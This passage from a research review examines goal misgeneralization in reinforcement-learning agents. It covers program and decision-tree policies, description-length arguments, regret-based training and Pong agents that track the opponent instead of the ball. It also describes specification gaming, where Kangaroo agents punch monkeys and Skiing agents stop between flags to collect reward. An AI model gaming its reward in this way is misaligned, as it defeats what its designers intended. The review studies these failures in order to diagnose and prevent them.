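| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

Of the neural drivers that had mastered G-Track-1, 76% finished G-Track-2 and 69% finished E-Road. Every driver that had mastered Aalborg finished both of its unseen tracks. Neural networks can therefore generalize to unseen tracks, but this required changing the reward, and more than half of the cautious drivers never learned their training track.

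Slow driving can't be the whole explanation either, because on G-Track-1 the NDPS programs were faster than the cautious networks and still finished both unseen tracks with all three seeds.

The PROPEL results fit the explanation better. PROPEL's hand-written starting controller took four to seven minutes per lap and never crashed on any of the five tracks. Verma and colleagues also used PROPEL to learn decision trees, which lapped faster than the programs on every track but generalized less well.

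Program policies may also generalize better because program search is a weaker optimizer. The programs it finds earn less reward on the training track than neural policies do, which may leave them less specialized to that track. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL would stop generalizing if they found programs that did better in training. If they are right, better search algorithms would remove the generalization advantage.

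### Karel again, with a smaller network

For Karel, Rajabpour and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a small, fully connected one that received the same perceptions as the programs, plus its own last action. The last action helps because an agent can have identical perceptions going up and down a staircase.

Each cell below gives the average return on the small training grid, followed by the return on the 100×100 grid.

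| Task | LEAPS | Recurrent network | Small network with last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.13, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.04 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81, 0.21 | 0.63, 0.15 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.36, 0.37 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.32, 0.02 | 0.59, 0.04 |

The small network scored 1.00 on four of the five large tasks, and LEAPS scored 1.00 on two. In TopOff, where the agent adds markers to squares that already have one, the program lost most of its score on the larger grid, while the network lost none.

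Rajabpour and colleagues attribute the improvement to restricted inputs combined with a simpler model. A network with fewer inputs can pick up fewer accidental correlations. Restricting the inputs can't have been enough by itself, since the recurrent network received the same perceptions and failed. The researchers also tried many training settings for the small network and, in three of the tasks, trained it on every possible placement of agent and goal. Still, as with GALOIS, much of the apparent advantage of programs came from the vocabulary.

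### Parking again, with more seeds

In parking, the programs' success rate fell less than the neural policies' when the spaces got smaller. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 neural policies, the latter with a standard method called deep Q-networks (DQN), and tested each policy from 100 starting positions. Spaces measured 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. The state machines' average success rate fell from 0.26 to 0.16, and the DQN policies' fell from 0.86 to 0.18.

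The networks have slightly higher test averages, but designers would normally discard a policy that hadn't mastered training. Two of the 30 state machines solved all 100 training positions, and both also solved all 100 test positions. Six of the 15 networks solved all the training positions, but none solved every test position. Two successes is a small sample, but if the type of policy made no difference and two of these eight policies generalized, the chance that both would be state machines is 1 in 28.

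The original paper presents the state machines much more favorably. If two in 30 training runs produce a perfect machine, a set of five runs would include at least one about 29% of the time. Inala and colleagues may have been lucky, or their setup may have worked better than the later one.

### Changing only the prior

None of these experiments varies only the strength of the preference for short programs. Silver and colleagues came close with the six grid games mentioned earlier. Their policies combine small tests with "and", "or" and "not". One test checks whether the square to the right of a possible move has a certain value. The prior favors policies with fewer and shorter tests.

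They removed parts of the method one at a time and played nine unfamiliar levels of each game, 54 in total:

| Version | Levels won |
|---|---|
| Full prior | 54 |
| Prior that counts tests but ignores their length | 50 |
| No prior | 47 |
| Neural network that receives the tests' results | 23 |
| The same network with a penalty for using many inputs | 10 |

Every row used the same vocabulary. Replacing the network with logical combinations of tests made the largest difference, adding 24 levels. The full prior added another 7, all in two games. The version without a prior still favored simplicity by trying the simplest tests first, so the full effect of brevity may be larger than 7 levels.

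This is fairly good evidence that a preference for short programs can help an agent that learns from a few demonstrations. Hocquette and Cropper similarly found that minimizing the size of logical rules helps when examples are scarce. But a preference for simplicity hurt the network, whose score fell from 23 to 10 when a penalty pushed it toward using fewer inputs. Winning a level also shows only that the agent is competent, not which goal it would pursue if two goals required different actions.

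### SparseMaze

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks understate the value of programs, because few of the tasks require anything that is hard for networks to learn. In an ordinary Karel maze, for instance, an agent can follow the wall on its right and needs no memory. They propose SparseMaze, which has corridors two squares wide and fewer walls to follow. To find the shortest route there, an agent has to keep track of where it has been, which a program can do with a queue or a stack.

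In FunSearch, a language model writes new versions of a program, an evaluator scores them, and high-scoring versions go into later prompts. After 21 rounds of FunSearch, the model Qwen 2.5-Coder had written a breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that examines all squares one step from the start, then all squares two steps away, and so on until it finds the goal. The program scored 1.00 on mazes of both 20×20 and 100×100 squares. A recurrent network scored 0.09 on the smaller mazes and 0.11 on the larger ones.

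The result comes from a single run of FunSearch and 30 seeds of the network. The network never learned the small mazes, so its score on the large ones is weak evidence of how well it generalizes.

The program and the network also received unequal inputs. Rajabpour and colleagues introduce SparseMaze as a task for an agent that senses only the squares around it, but the program they print reads the complete map of walls and the goal's position. Breadth-first search needs something like this because it switches between distant squares as it works, and they acknowledge that it assumes the agent can "jump around" the maze. Their criticism of the earlier Karel comparison therefore applies here too, with the program now receiving far more information than the network.

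The search does not appear to have favored short programs, since the evaluator scored programs by their return. The program it found is more than 30 lines long, much longer than a wall follower would be. If following the wall had worked in every training maze, a preference for short programs would have selected the wall follower.

### Policies written by language models

A language model gives program search a different kind of prior, because it tends to write code that resembles what people write for the task in the prompt. The SparseMaze prompt states that the agent must reach a goal marker and names the variable that holds the marker's position. In the coin room, this would be like adding `go_to` and `coin` to the language and then specifying the coin as the goal. This prior may protect against proxies better than brevity does, but the protection comes from what the designers wrote. If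 the evaluator measures only reward, a program that pursues an equally successful proxy would still survive.

Language models are better at choosing a program's structure than its numbers. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that replaces every number in a generated program with an adjustable parameter, usually fewer than 20 per program. A separate optimizer tunes these parameters in simulation, and the system includes the best programs in later prompts. Tuning raised the reward on all five control tasks, for example from 533 to 591 for swinging up a pendulum and from 33.8 to 152.5 for a simulated four-legged robot.

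These are gains in capability. Researchers could also use the method to test the conjecture about weak optimization, by running the tuned and untuned versions of one program on altered robots or terrain. If the tuned versions scored higher in training but lower after the change, that would support the conjecture. Brevity couldn't explain the difference, because both versions would have the same structure.

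*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) searches for programs that assign factory jobs to machines, without using a language model or a neural teacher. The method randomly changes parts of a program, tunes its numbers and keeps the best version. Each program uses `if` statements to choose among five established scheduling rules, such as doing the shortest job first. It can draw on five summaries of the factory's state, such as the share of machines available. The search scores programs by when the last job finishes, so it can't pick up a proxy from a neural teacher, but it can still produce a program that follows a proxy.

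### Competence and goals

Most failures in these experiments are failures of competence. A car that leaves the track or hits a neighboring car isn't skillfully pursuing some other goal, so better generalization in racing or parking is not evidence that the agent has avoided learning a proxy goal.

The benefits of readability in these studies were also gains in competence. Trivedi and colleagues asked non-experts to improve LEAPS programs for three tasks. Three edits raised the reward by 97.1% on average, and five raised it by 125%. Verma and colleagues proved that their acceleration program makes no sudden changes while engine speed is steady, but such a proof wouldn't help anyone notice a proxy goal.

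Karel's Maze task comes closer to a test of goals, but it doesn't separate the goal of reaching the marker from that of following the wall. The agent can detect a marker only on its own square. If a maze has no loops, an agent that follows the wall eventually passes through every corridor, so it reaches the marker without looking for it. On a 100×100 grid this takes fewer than 20,000 moves, not counting turns, and Rajabpour and colleagues allowed 100,000 steps. A program or network that ignored the marker could therefore score 1.00.

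One could distinguish the two goals by putting the marker in the middle of a large open room, where an agent that follows the wall would circle forever. To find the marker with Karel's perceptions, an agent would have to sweep the whole floor, much as it does in Harvester, the task whose solution was longer than most of the programs LEAPS had learned from. The proxy, following the wall, would probably be the shorter program, and a search that favors short programs would return it if every training maze had narrow corridors. A decision-tree agent trained with a method called SYMPOL did learn to follow the wall.

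## A decision-tree agent that follows the wall, and how counterexamples correct it

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams et al., 2024) introduced SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning. Readable trees are more commonly made by training a neural policy and then fitting a tree to its actions, but the tree can perform much worse than the policy. On a pendulum task where scores closer to zero are better, the neural policy scored −169 in validation, and a small tree fitted to its actions scored −1,251 in the test. SYMPOL's tree scored −305 in validation and −323 in the test.

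### Training the tree itself

Each test in the tree compares one observed feature with a threshold and sends the agent down one of two branches. The leaf at the end of the path determines the action. SYMPOL starts with a complete tree seven tests deep, which has 127 tests and 128 leaves.

It trains the tree by policy gradient, the usual method for neural policies. The agent plays for a while, and training then shifts the policy's parameters in the direction that makes the more successful actions likelier. This is difficult for a tree because its tests have yes-or-no answers. SYMPOL writes each test as

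$$\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-\tau)}}\right),$$

where $s_i$ is the observed feature and $\tau$ is the threshold. The result is 1 if the feature is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. A tiny change in $\tau$ usually leaves the rounded result unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. SYMPOL therefore rounds when the agent acts but ignores the rounding when it calculates the gradient. It treats the choice of feature for each test in a similar way. The agent always acts according to an ordinary tree, and training still has a direction to follow. Training also uses a neural critic, which the finished agent doesn't need.

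After training, Marton and colleagues remove branches that the agent can never reach. The pruned trees averaged 50.5 nodes (tests and leaves) across five control tasks, with averages for individual tasks between 23 and 79.

These trees are small, but SYMPOL doesn't search for the shortest one, and its objective doesn't penalize size. It uses weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that often keeps neural networks simple, but here the penalty only makes it easier for a test to switch features. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) adds that the gradient shows at best whether a test's current feature is suitable, not which feature to try next. Finding a good one often takes trial and error, so SYMPOL can easily miss a shorter tree that works equally well. The smallest trees in the comparison, averaging 16.5 nodes, came from another method and performed very poorly.

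### Following the wall

DistShift is a MiniGrid task in which the agent has to reach a goal square without stepping into lava. In every training episode, the goal was in the top right corner and the lava was in the same place. The agent saw only a three-by-three patch of squares. SYMPOL's decision tree scored 0.939, close to the neural policy's 0.951.

When Marton and colleagues read the tree, they found that it mostly kept an empty square on the agent's left, which made the agent follow the wall. The tree also kept the agent from stepping into lava, but had no way of getting it around the lava. This behavior was enough for the agent to reach the top right corner.

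Marton and colleagues then moved the goal and the lava. In one run the agent followed the wall until it reached the lava and got stuck, which could be a simple loss of capability. In another run it walked past the goal before getting stuck at the lava, which is better evidence that it wasn't seeking the goal. They report that the neural policies behaved the same way. They show example runs but no success rates, so we can't tell how often each type of policy failed.

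So the agent learned a proxy despite having a small tree and a narrow view. Searching for the shortest tree probably wouldn't have helped, because the training level never changed. The tree only had to produce one successful route, and tests for the goal would have made it longer without earning more reward.

Reading the tree helped because it exposed the fault before anyone had built a test for it. But the readers had the advantage of knowing that the goal had never moved and that DistShift was meant for studying this kind of failure. Training a tree directly wasn't essential here either, since trees copied from the neural policy scored 0.952 and 0.954 on DistShift. Someone could have read one of those and used it as the agent.

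Marton and colleagues then retrained the tree with domain randomization, which means varying features of the training levels at random. They randomized the positions of the goal and the lava. The new tree amounts to this:

```
if goal on left: turn left
else if goal on right: turn right
else if wall two squares ahead:
    if goal diagonally ahead on right:
        if lava on right: turn left
        else: go forward
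    else if goal directly ahead: go forward
    else: turn left
else if lava directly ahead: turn right
else: go forward
```

Four of the agent's seven tests check for the goal, and in the example runs it avoids the lava and reaches the goal. But its code shows that it would still walk into lava directly ahead when there is a wall two squares ahead, the goal is diagonally ahead on the right, and there is no lava on its right. Training would correct this only if the random levels included that arrangement often enough.

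The agent also doesn't head for a distant goal. Like a wall follower in Karel's Maze, it would never find a goal in the middle of a large empty room. It learned something closer to "patrol the room and take the goal if it comes within reach", which is enough in a small room.

### The cost of an exception

Marton and colleagues randomized the levels throughout retraining. A learner that minimizes description length might need only a few randomized levels, and we can use the coin room to calculate how many.

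Take 10,000 training levels, the 20-bit proxy that walks right to the wall, and the 40-bit program that goes to the coin. Suppose that in one level the coin lies above the bottom row, so the proxy misses it. Under MDL the proxy can still win, but its description must now identify the level where it fails. Picking out one level in 10,000 takes

$$\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3 \text{ bits}.$$

The proxy's total is 33.3 bits, which is still less than 40, so the learner keeps it. With two such levels, the cost of identifying them is

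$$\log_2\binom{10{,}000}{2} \approx 25.6 \text{ bits}.$$

The proxy's total rises to 45.6 bits and the intended program wins. As odds, that is about 105 to 1 in favor of the proxy after one counterexample and 48 to 1 against it after two. (The description also has to give the number of exceptions, but if that number takes up a fixed amount of space, the cost is the same for both programs.)

Training an agent only to maximize average reward provides much weaker pressure to abandon the proxy. With two counterexamples, an agent that keeps the proxy loses 0.02% of the available reward, a difference that randomness in training could easily mask.

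The number of counterexamples needed depends on how many levels there are:

| Training levels | Counterexamples needed | Share of levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 0.002% |
| 2,000,000 | 1 | 0.00005% |

Ordinary levels alone can't separate the two goals, but adding more of them gives each counterexample more weight, because identifying one level in a larger set takes more bits. A longer intended program needs more counterexamples. If it were 200 bits longer than the proxy instead of 20, it would need 20 counterexamples among 10,000 levels.

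This is the clearest way description length could help against goal misgeneralization. But it depends on several assumptions, and small changes to the example can bring the proxy back.

The search has to be exact. The proxy with two exceptions takes 45.6 bits in total, so the learner must consider programs of up to 11 tokens to be sure of finding a shorter description. There are about 18 trillion strings of 11 tokens, though most aren't valid programs. A search that stops at the first program to win 99.9% of levels will return the proxy. A gradient method like SYMPOL's isn't guaranteed to find the shortest description either.

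The data also have to be free of noise. Suppose the scoring system wrongly records a failure in ten ordinary levels, whichever program is running. Both descriptions now have to list those ten, and the proxy's has to list twelve exceptions in all. The two extra ones add only

$$\log_2\binom{10{,}000}{12}-\log_2\binom{10{,}000}{10}\approx 19.5 \text{ bits},$$

because an exception is less surprising when there are already ten others. That is just under the 20 bits the proxy saves, so the learner keeps the proxy until it sees a third counterexample.

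The language must be able to express the intended goal. Without `coin_right` and `at_coin`, no program can refer to the coin. The learner would have to choose between the proxy with a growing list of exceptions and a longer program, such as one that sweeps every row. The sweep would collect the coin without referring to it, much as the retrained tree finds the goal by patrolling.

The counterexamples also have to rule out other proxies. Changing one word of the intended program gives

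```
while not at_coin do if clear_right right else up end
```

This program walks right to the wall and then climbs until it reaches the coin. It is also 40 bits long. If both counterexamples have the coin against the right-hand wall, it fits all 10,000 levels and ties with the intended program. When coins are placed at random above the bottom row, both land against that wall one time in a hundred.

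Finally, as in the earlier example with 200 moved coins, the learner mustn't give program length much extra weight. If each bit of program counts as more than about 1.3 bits of exceptions, two counterexamples are too few to correct the agent.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues take a different approach to rare counterexamples, which doesn't involve description length. They change what training tries to achieve. Instead of maximizing average reward, the agent minimizes its greatest expected regret, where regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy in a level:

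$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Their first theorem shows why average reward is not enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in use, and suppose that in each of these levels some policy that is optimal for the proxy loses more than $C$ of the true return. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training may return a policy that is optimal for the proxy but falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best true return in use.

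The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. In the coin room with two counterexamples, this loss is 0.0002, but it rises to about 0.91 if the coin is later placed at random.

The theorem concerns only what training may return. An MDL learner with two counterexamples rejects the proxy although the loss is tiny.

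The second theorem considers a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum is zero. Training considers every possible distribution $\Lambda$ of levels, including the one the agent will meet in use, which means that

$$G^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{use}})\le\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)\le\varepsilon.$$

The agent therefore comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under any shift, as long as the new levels were among those that training could have chosen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that only policies of this kind have this guarantee. The coin room's proxy lacks it if even one possible level puts the coin out of its reach, because its regret on that level is 1 however rare the level is.

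Both results assume that the agent can observe the whole level. If it can't, perhaps no policy does well on every level, and the guarantee weakens depending on how much regret is unavoidable. The method also needs a correct reward in the rare levels. If the reward there is wrong, focusing training on those levels could teach the agent the wrong behavior.

When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on the levels where the agents' reward was lowest, the training set filled up with impossible levels. In a maze task, about 80% of the stored levels had no route to the target, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The agents performed badly even in ordinary levels. An impossible level gives low reward but has no regret, because no policy could do better in it.

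### Mice, cheese and keys

They tested the idea with neural agents in three grid worlds of 13 by 13 squares, in which a mouse moves through a maze:

- In "cheese in the corner", the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy is to go to that corner.
- In "cheese on a dish", the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish.
- In "keys and chests", a version of the game from Koch and colleagues' experiments, training levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The proxy is again to collect more keys than necessary.

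The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. They compared domain randomization, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, with two methods that select levels with high estimated regret. The simpler one, PLR, stores up to 4,096 of these levels and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the results if their estimated regret is high.

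With domain randomization, agents in the corner and key tasks pursued the proxy until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1% was enough to prevent this. In CoinRun, a small share of levels with moved coins had been enough, so the share needed depends on the task. The agents that failed still did well in ordinary levels and pursued the proxy skillfully in the others.

In the corner task, agents trained for 200 million steps, with 256 new levels every 32,768 steps, for a total of about 1.56 million levels. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of levels, or roughly 15,600, the agents still misgeneralized. Listing that many exceptions would take about 126,000 bits, so an exact MDL learner would abandon a program that failed in all of them unless the intended program was at least that many bits longer. This comparison leaves out the search for the intended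 program, which may be the harder part.

All the regret-based methods worked in the corner task when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked at lower shares. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regrets, which the researchers calculated by solving each maze with a graph algorithm. It was robust in all three tasks, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. The regret-based methods used the same number of training steps as domain randomization but took about twice as long, because estimating regret also required playing levels.

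Training for longer also shows an agent more rare levels. In the dish task with 0.1% distinguishing levels, domain randomization gradually stopped producing agents that misgeneralize as training continued past 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization didn't make agents as robust as most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million.

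The dish task also shows how the form of the input can favor a proxy. To encourage the proxy, the researchers gave the agent the dish's position in six channels and the cheese's position in only one. With a single channel for the dish, all the methods were somewhat robust, even when distinguishing levels were rare. Extra channels made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

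A program search could have a similar problem. If the language had six names for the dish and one for the cheese, six programs would go to the dish and one would go to the cheese, all equally short. In levels that don't separate the goals, a learner that broke ties at random would choose the dish six times out of seven.

### Where the proxy persisted

The second theorem assumes that training gets close to the lowest possible worst-case regret, and the methods in these experiments didn't always do so. PLR can only replay levels that it has already drawn, so it became less reliable as distinguishing levels became rarer. In the main experiments, ACCEL could move the walls and the mouse but not the cheese, so neither method could create a distinguishing level if the original mixture had none. When the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese as well, it prevented misgeneralization even without distinguishing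 levels in the original mixture. This doesn't require anyone to guess the proxy, but someone has to let the cheese's position vary.

The researchers tested 122 different cheese positions in one maze. More advanced methods succeeded on more of them, but some agents that did well on average still failed when the cheese was in particular squares.

The worst failure came from estimating regret. Regret depends on the best possible return, which nobody knows outside simple mazes, so practical methods have to approximate it. One estimate takes the best return the agent has achieved in a level and subtracts its current average. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in the key task. The estimate was too low in the levels that mattered, those with few chests, because high returns are hard to reach there by chance.

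In the coin room, an agent that always walks right has never collected a coin placed above the bottom row. Its best and average returns in such a level are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 1. The level looks uninteresting until a random action leads the agent to the coin.

Other ways of choosing levels can have the same weakness. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses levels by "learnability", which is high when the agent solves a level sometimes but not always. An agent that always follows a proxy never solves the levels that would expose it, so those levels have low learnability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say researchers haven't yet studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), Mead, Lacerda and colleagues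 argue that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that the problem gets worse in larger environments. Their new estimate outperformed the existing ones, but that doesn't establish whether it also finds levels that expose proxies.

A program search could use high-regret levels too. After each search, the designers would run the chosen program on many candidate levels, add those with the highest regret to the training set and search again. In the coin room, they would have only 99 coin positions to try, and 90 of them would expose the proxy. A few rounds would supply more than the two counterexamples that MDL needs and also catch the program that climbs the right-hand wall. This works only if the designers can generate such levels and score them correctly. If they can't, they may still be able to remove the misleading feature from what the agent observes, as researchers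 have done with Pong agents that watch the opponent instead of the ball.

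## Pong agents that watch the opponent instead of the ball

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. The first to 21 points wins, so results range from −21 to 21. An agent is supposed to track the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that their agents used the opponent's position to place the paddle instead. They noticed this by reading a decision tree and fixed it by removing the opponent from the agent's observations.

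### From the screen to a decision tree

They call their agents SCoBots, short for successive concept bottleneck agents. Everything the agent knows about the game has to pass through a layer of concepts that people can name. Building one takes four steps:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their type, current and previous position, size, color and orientation.
2. Functions written by people compute relations from this list, such as an object's speed or the vertical distance between two objects.
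3. A small neural network, with two layers of 64 units, learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these numbers.
4. An algorithm called VIPER copies the network into a decision tree, much as NDPS copied a neural driver into a program.

For the first step, the researchers read the objects from the game's memory, a method that makes almost no errors. On nine Atari games, SCoBots did about as well as networks that see pixels. In Pong, their average score was 17.2, compared with 16.4 for the pixel network.

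Without the relations from the second step, the trees got worse in six of the nine games, while the networks got noticeably worse in only one. A network can work out a distance from two positions, but a tree that tests one number at a time can only approximate it with many tests. Adding relations to the vocabulary makes a good policy much shorter, as adding `go_to` did in the coin room.

### Following the wrong object

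A person can see why a tree chose an action by following the path of tests from the top of the tree to that action. In Pong, the path depended mostly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then found that the game makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every 10 frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%.

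A rough calculation shows how good a cue that is. The playing area is about 156 pixels high. If the ball is equally likely to be at any height, its height has a standard deviation of about 45 pixels, and the typical error in estimating it from the opponent's height is

$$45 \times \sqrt{1-0.996^2} \approx 4 \text{ pixels}.$$

The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it can be off by up to 8 pixels in either direction and still hit the ball. Ordinary games therefore give the agent little reason to look at the ball itself.

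The tests used two altered versions of Pong. In one, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In the other, the "lazy" opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. When the opponent was hidden, both the trees and the pixel networks dropped to about the level of random play.

Importance maps, a common diagnostic that highlights the parts of the picture that most affect a decision, had not revealed the problem in the pixel networks. The maps had marked the ball and both paddles, which is consistent with sensible play, but they show only which objects matter and not how the agent uses them.

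Whether this counts as goal misgeneralization is debatable. The agent may still have the right goal, hitting the ball, and merely use an unreliable cue to locate it. Hiding the opponent can't settle this, because an agent that loses an input it relied on may just become incompetent. The lazy opponent is a better test because it stays on the screen, so the agent can keep following it. But the published results are scores, which don't show how closely the agent's paddle kept to the lazy opponent's height.

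### Why a short rule would use the same cue

Suppose we write the two policies in a language like the coin room's:

```
if opponent_lower down else up
if ball_lower down else up
```

Both have 5 tokens, so both are 20 bits long and a simplicity prior can't choose between them.

The ball also flickers, which Delfosse and colleagues suggest is why the agents preferred the opponent's steadier position. (Their SCoBots got the objects from memory rather than from the picture, so it's not certain how much the flicker affected them.) A program that relies on the ball has to deal with the moments when it disappears:

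```
if ball_hidden stay else if ball_lower down else up
```

That takes 9 tokens, or 36 bits, and the odds become $2^{16}$, about 65,000 to one, in favor of watching the opponent. The shorter ball program could be left unchanged, but it would make mistakes whenever the ball vanishes, and MDL adds bits for those mistakes. The opponent's small delay also causes some errors, so the exact balance depends on the game, but nothing here makes the intended cue take fewer bits.

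The same problem appeared in a system that limits program size. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, which copies a trained neural network into a decision tree with a fixed maximum number of leaves. Each test in the tree compares one feature, or the difference between two features, with a threshold. INTERPRETER then turns the tree into Python code and merges redundant branches. In Pong, trees with as few as 16 nodes could outscore the network they were copied from, but the short Pong program the researchers examined used the opponent's height in one of its six tests.

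The researchers replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` by hand. The edited program played ordinary Pong equally well and no longer lost performance against the lazy opponent. The two programs have the same length, so even a search that started from scratch couldn't have used length to choose between them. The comparison isn't a full test of a simplicity prior, though, because INTERPRETER imitates a network and can inherit its reliance on the opponent's position.

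### Reading and editing

Delfosse and colleagues had repaired their SCoBots differently, by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agents could play with the opponent visible or hidden. They averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, so the missing information did not hurt their performance. They played well without it by returning steep shots that the opponent has trouble catching.

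This repair changes the vocabulary, as removing `clear_right` does in the coin room. It works only if the designers know which feature to remove and the agent can do without it. Color is irrelevant in Pong, for example, but an agent playing MsPacman needs it to tell dangerous ghosts from vulnerable ones.

Another option was to change the reward. Agents that got extra reward for keeping the paddle near the ball's height didn't rely on the opponent. The researchers added this reward mainly to speed up learning, since a random agent needs about 2,230 steps to score its first point in Pong. With the extra reward, a beginning agent hit a winning shot about every 820 steps.

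All these repairs required someone to notice the problem, which is possible even when a program is long. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that trees copied from neural networks often grow so deep that people struggle to understand them. But the reader of a SCoBot only has to follow one path at a time, and a balanced tree with 1,000 leaves has paths of about ten tests. A person can therefore find a proxy in a program that no simplicity prior would have selected, although each path explains only one situation.

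Reading the path through the tree only partly explained the agent's behavior. Watching the opponent is reasonable in Pong, and a good player might do it to aim away from the other paddle. The tree seemed suspicious because it ignored the ball, and the researchers still had to study the opponent's movements to understand why that had worked.

In a user study, 19 machine learning practitioners rated Pong policies from four systems on how easily they could see which inputs mattered, how the policy used them, and whether it acted for the right reasons. INTERPRETER's programs got the highest ratings, ahead of NUDGE's rules and SCoBots. These ratings are opinions about readability, so a study that planted a proxy in some of the programs and counted how many readers found it would be more informative.

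### When the reward is at fault

The failure in Kangaroo looks similar but has a different cause. A mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys, but she also gets points for punching monkeys. Agents tend to learn to stay on the bottom floor and punch, because this can earn more reward than climbing. This is specification gaming, so even a perfect search over programs, with or without a preference for short ones, would return a program that punches monkeys.

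Here Delfosse and colleagues had to change the reward. They added points for moving toward the joey, and the new agents completed the level.

Such corrections can go wrong too. In Skiing, the researchers wanted the agent to pass between pairs of flags, so they added a reward based on its distance from the flags. The agent learned to stop between two flags, so the researchers then had to add a reward for speed.

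With a readable program, a person can sometimes fix the behavior without changing the reward. In Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the agents learned to shoot enemies and rarely brought the divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of INTERPRETER's program that makes the submarine go up once it has picked up a diver. The share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. A person supplied the correction, as with the edit to NUDGE's rules for 3Fishes, so the gain isn't evidence about the search.

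### Simpler games, lower scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar failures in other Atari games. The source code of these games isn't public, so the researchers built HackAtari, a tool that alters a game by overwriting values in its memory while it runs. (*JAXtari* (2026) instead offers rewritten Atari-style games whose rules researchers can edit directly.) HackAtari has more than 224 variations, most intended to make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The researchers tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games, without further training.

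To check that the altered games were no harder, the researchers recruited people online to play 15 of the games. Each person practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played an altered version for 15. The paper reports 134 participants in one place and 128 in others. The figure of 128 appears to be correct, because in the paper's detailed account 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions.

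People scored higher on 13 of the 15 altered games. The table shows average scores before and after the change for people and for two neural agents trained with PPO. One agent was given ordinary pixels and the other was given images with everything except the objects blacked out.

| Altered game | People | PPO, pixels | PPO, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player colored red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → 80 |
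| Pong, lazy opponent | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 18 → 12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 |
| Frostbite, ice floes still and aligned | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 278 → 11 |
| MsPacman, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 5,195 → 281 |

In Freeway, where the only task is to get a chicken across a road, the agent that received only objects as input never succeeded when the cars stood still.

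To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract the random agent's score $R$ from each score $M$ and calculate the relative change:

$$\frac{(M_{\text{altered}}-R_{\text{altered}})-(M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}}|}.$$

In Pong, random play scores −20.6 in both versions. Measured from that baseline, the pixel agent's score fell 85% against the lazy opponent, while people's rose 55%. But the agent's raw score of −15 against that opponent was only slightly worse than people's −12. People also had more practice by the time they reached the altered game and could keep learning while they played it, whereas the agents' policies were fixed. The human results are good evidence that most of the altered games weren't harder, but they exaggerate the difference in how well people and agents adapt.

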